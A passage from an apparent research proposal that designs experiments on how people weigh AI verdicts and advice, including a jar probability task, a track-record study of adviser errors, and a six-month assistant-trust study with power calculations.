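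*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether news stories were true. On average, people gave the AI's prediction about half the weight of their own first impression (95% interval 0.33 to 0.67). Their impressions were barely better than chance, while the AI was right 75% of the time, so the researchers calculated that people should have given its prediction about 18 times as much weight as their impression. They recommend experiments that vary the accuracy of both the AI and people's first impressions.

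The jar experiment would do this by adapting a task from *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026). Participants guessed how many balls in an urn were red, using some balls they had drawn themselves and some their partner had drawn. The researchers varied how many balls each person in the pair drew.

In the proposed version, a computer picks one of two jars at random. The red jar contains 60% red balls and 40% blue ones, and the blue jar the reverse. The participant sees one, five or nine balls from the chosen jar, and then one of the following:

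- nothing more;
- a verdict, "red jar" or "blue jar", from an AI that is right 88% of the time;
- the same kind of verdict from an AI that is right 60% of the time;
- a second set of balls, with five more of one colour than of the other.

The participant then states how likely the red jar is and earns a bonus for accuracy. After practice rounds that show how often each AI is right, each participant plays 48 rounds, 12 of each kind. The AIs give no reasons for their verdicts. Participants don't enter an estimate before the verdict, so they have no earlier estimate to defend.

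Each extra red ball multiplies the odds on the red jar by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Five extra red balls multiply them by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which makes the five balls exactly as informative as a verdict from the better AI. The second set of balls therefore shows how people combine their own evidence with equally good evidence that doesn't come from an authority.

The table shows what a participant should say after the better AI has said "blue jar". In the last column, people average their own probability with the AI's.

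| Extra red balls the participant saw | Chance of red jar before the verdict | Evidence added together | Own evidence replaced | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 16% | 12% | 36% |
| 3 | 77% | 31% | 12% | 44% |
| 5 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% |

To analyse the results, researchers can use log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence then simply add up. Write L for the log odds of the participant's final answer, E for the log odds implied by their own balls, and A for the log odds implied by the AI's verdict or the second set of balls. Let T be 1 if the extra information came from the better AI and 0 if it came from the second set. The regression is

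L = a + bE + cA + T(dE + fA) + error.

The participant's own evidence has a weight of b after the second set of balls and b + d after the AI's verdict. If people add the verdict to their evidence, d is 0. If the verdict replaces their evidence, b + d is 0.

In the table, E rises by 1.62, from 0.41 in the top row to 2.03 in the bottom row. The weight people give their own evidence is the change in L divided by this increase. If they add the evidence together, L rises from −1.62 to 0, so the weight is 1. If they let the verdict replace their evidence, L stays at −2.03 and the weight is 0. If they average the probabilities, L rises from −0.58 to 0 and the weight is about 0.36.

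An averager could therefore look like someone who partly defers. This is a realistic worry because *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* found that people tend to give an algorithm the same weight whether or not they have useful information of their own. The weaker AI helps to identify averagers. If someone has seen five extra red balls and the weaker AI also says "red jar", adding the AI's evidence to their own raises their confidence in the red jar from 88% to 92%, but averaging lowers it to 74%.

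Each of the following results would count against a theory:

- **Weighing as evidence:** d is clearly negative, so people use their own balls less after the AI's verdict than after equally informative balls.
- **Pre-emption:** b + d stays close to b, even though participants rate the better AI as much more accurate than themselves.
- **Source cues:** f is zero or negative, so the AI's verdict has no more influence than equally informative balls.
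- **Conviction by reasons:** c + f is clearly positive, so people follow a verdict that comes with no reasons.

The jar experiment can't test respect for rules, because nobody tells the participants what to do.

Participants must also know that the AI drew its own balls and did not see theirs. If it had seen theirs too, its verdict would already reflect them, and even a rational person would give their own balls less weight. Telling participants that the draws were separate may not be enough, since *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) builds on evidence that people neglect the overlap between sources of information. The researchers should test whether participants understood, and could tell a separate group that the AI did see their balls. People who weigh evidence should use their own balls less in that group, whereas under complete pre-emption people would ignore their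 own balls in both groups.

The jar experiment should also show all balls automatically, because how they appear can affect how people respond to them. In an online experiment with 4,489 people, Conlon and colleagues found that participants responded 17% less to a partner's draws than to their own, although 77% said they had treated both the same. When participants' own draws appeared automatically instead of after a click, the gap was 4% and could have been due to chance.

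An average weight can also hide differences between people. Lu and colleagues estimated that about 20% of people gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression and 46% gave it much less. The rest were hard to classify. With 48 rounds per person, researchers could estimate a rough weight for each participant and look at the distribution.

Because every participant sees both the AI's verdicts and the second sets of balls, the experiment needs about 8/s² people, where s is the average of d divided by the SD of d across people. If that SD is 0.6, detecting an average of −0.1 takes 8 × (0.6/0.1)² = 288 people. The 0.6 is a guess that a pilot study should check. Recruiting 350 would allow for people who fail the comprehension questions.

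### Why do past errors sometimes make no difference?

In the study by Jones and colleagues, an AI's errors reduced its influence only when students saw the correct answers. In the study by Landes and colleagues, a chatbot that had just given absurd advice was no less influential than a useful one. The studies differed in feedback, in subject (factual questions or moral dilemmas) and in the kind of error.

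The kind of error an adviser makes could matter even when people get no feedback. Jones and colleagues discuss an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people learned how good an adviser was without seeing the right answers. The participants may have noticed guesses that were obviously far off, such as dating the US Constitution to 1450. A false answer is harder to notice when a fluent argument supports it.

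The track-record experiment would vary all of these at random, along with the source label and the reasons.

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Questions | Factual, or everyday moral dilemmas |
| Adviser's first four answers | Sound, wrong but plausible, or absurd |
| Feedback on those answers | A panel's verdict, or none |
| Source label | AI, or human expert |
| Adviser's last four answers | With reasons, or a recommendation only |

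Participants first answer 20 questions alone, then get advice on eight of them. The first four establish the adviser's record, and the last four test its influence. As in the study by Jones and colleagues, the adviser agrees with the participant on two of the first four and disagrees on the other two. On the last four it always disagrees, using texts the researchers wrote beforehand, so people in different groups can read the same words.

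Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so it is hard to give the same feedback on both kinds of question. To solve this, the researchers can have a panel judge all the advice in advance. Participants who get feedback would read, for example, that nine out of ten panel members rejected the adviser's answer. To keep such feedback true, the researchers would use only advice on which the panel nearly agreed.

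The outcome is how far people move towards the advised answer on a 100-point slider. Another 400 people answer twice without advice, to measure how much answers change without it. The version without reasons includes filler that supports neither option, so that it is as long as the version with reasons.

If feedback explains the conflict, a bad record should reduce influence only when people see the panel's verdicts, whatever the subject. If the subject explains it, a bad record should reduce influence on factual questions but hardly at all on moral ones, even when people see the verdicts. If the kind of error explains it, absurd and plausible errors should have different effects on the same questions with the same feedback. It's hard to predict which kind would reduce influence more, because people notice absurd errors more easily but may also dismiss them as glitches.

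The same experiment tests the theories. Weighing would be less plausible if people knew that the panel had rejected all of an adviser's answers to factual questions but still followed it as much as an adviser with a perfect record. Conviction by reasons would be less plausible if the record or the label changed the influence of an identical argument, or if a recommendation without reasons shifted people's views more than views drifted in the group without advice. If the label had a negligible effect, that would count against the label as a cue, but not against other cues, such as a confident tone.

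For pre-emption, the best evidence comes from advisers whom the panel always supported. If people accept such an adviser as an authority, adding reasons should make little difference, so a large effect would count against the theory. Reactions to absurd advice are also informative. *Preemptive Authority* argues that laypeople shouldn't use their own knowledge of a subject against an expert's judgment. Participants who trust the human expert less just because the advice sounds absurd to them are doing what this view mostly forbids.

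The researchers should wait until after the last answer to ask participants what they remember of the adviser's record. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, which gave no feedback, students rated the always-wrong AI as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet followed both about equally. Asking earlier might prompt people to act on suspicions they would otherwise ignore.

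The hardest comparison is whether feedback changes the effect of a bad record more for factual questions than for moral ones. With N people in total, the standard error is 2/√N for a main effect, 4/√N for an interaction between two things and 8/√N for one between three. To detect a three-way interaction of 0.3 SD, the researchers need

(2.8 × 8 / 0.3)² ≈ 5,600 people.

Each person gives four final answers, and an average of four varies less than a single answer. If the answers correlate at 0.3 with each other, the required sample falls to about 48% of that size. But there are three kinds of record, and comparing any two uses only two-thirds of the participants, so the required sample then rises by half. The experiment therefore needs about 4,000 people, plus the 400 who get no advice.

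### Does authority build up over months?

People who already trusted the chatbot built by Velez and colleagues seemed to be more influenced by its covert arguments than others were (0.060 SD versus 0.021 SD). The difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers did not assign trust at random.

The six-month experiment would instead randomize the experiences that might create trust. Participants would use a general assistant, like the one Velez and colleagues built, for whatever they liked. For a random half, a second system would check the assistant's factual claims and correct errors before the assistant replied. The other half would get ordinary answers, so the researchers would not deliberately make anyone's assistant worse. Everyone would receive a weekly list of answers that turned out to be wrong, since users might otherwise never notice the difference.

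The researchers would also randomize the assistant's manner, giving half of each group a warm, personal assistant and the other half a polite but plain one.

After one month and again after six months, participants would give their opinions on two obscure policies. The assistant would argue for one of them, chosen at random, and any change in support for the other would show how much opinions drift on their own. The assistants would all present the same prewritten argument, so only the participant's history with the assistant would differ.

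Before the six-month test, the experimenters would replace the assistants of a random half of the participants with a model from another company. It would have a new name and appearance but present the same argument. If the more reliable assistant's advantage disappeared after the replacement, its authority belonged to that particular assistant. If the advantage remained, people had probably come to trust AI in general. The new assistant should start without any record of earlier conversations, because a replacement that already knows someone might inherit some of its predecessor's authority. Users of the platform built by Velez and colleagues, for example, could bring a "handoff document" from their old assistant.

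At the end, participants would also play some rounds of the jar task with verdicts from their assistant, and the coins task from Suri and colleagues, with a costly rule that the assistant had chosen. These results would count against the theories:

| Theory | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Weighing as evidence | Users know which errors their assistant made, but reliability has no effect on its influence |
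| Pre-emption | People who had the more reliable assistant, and regard it as an authority, use their own evidence in the jar task as much as everyone else |
| Source cues | A warm manner makes no difference to influence |
| Respect for rules | People follow the assistant's rule in the coins task more often if it has been reliable |
| Conviction by reasons | The same argument persuades people more when it comes from an assistant that has been reliable |

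The result for weighing needs careful interpretation, because an assistant's record on recipes and travel is little evidence of how accurate it will be about an obscure policy. The jar task is a better test if the researchers don't tell people how accurate the assistant is at it, so that people have to judge from experience.

Suppose the argument shifts opinions by 0.36 SD when it comes from the ordinary assistant and by 0.45 SD when it comes from the more reliable one, and that replacing the assistant removes this advantage. The interaction is then 0.09 SD, and detecting it takes

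(2.8 × 4 / 0.09)² ≈ 15,500 people.

If earlier answers reduce this by four-fifths, as they roughly did for Velez and colleagues, 3,100 are enough. To collect those answers without drawing attention to the test policies, the researchers could ask about them in regular surveys alongside twenty or so other policies.

If only 60% of participants answer the final survey after six months, the study would need to enroll about 5,200 people. Velez and colleagues paid up to $6 a week for surveys and regular use, and $10 for the final survey. At those rates, the payments would total at most about $860,000.

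To limit unequal dropout, the researchers should invite everyone to the final survey, including people who have stopped using the assistant. They should also record how much participants use other assistants. Someone who asks a different chatbot most of their questions barely experiences the difference the experiment is meant to create. If many participants do this, a small effect could mean only that the two groups had similar experiences over the six months.
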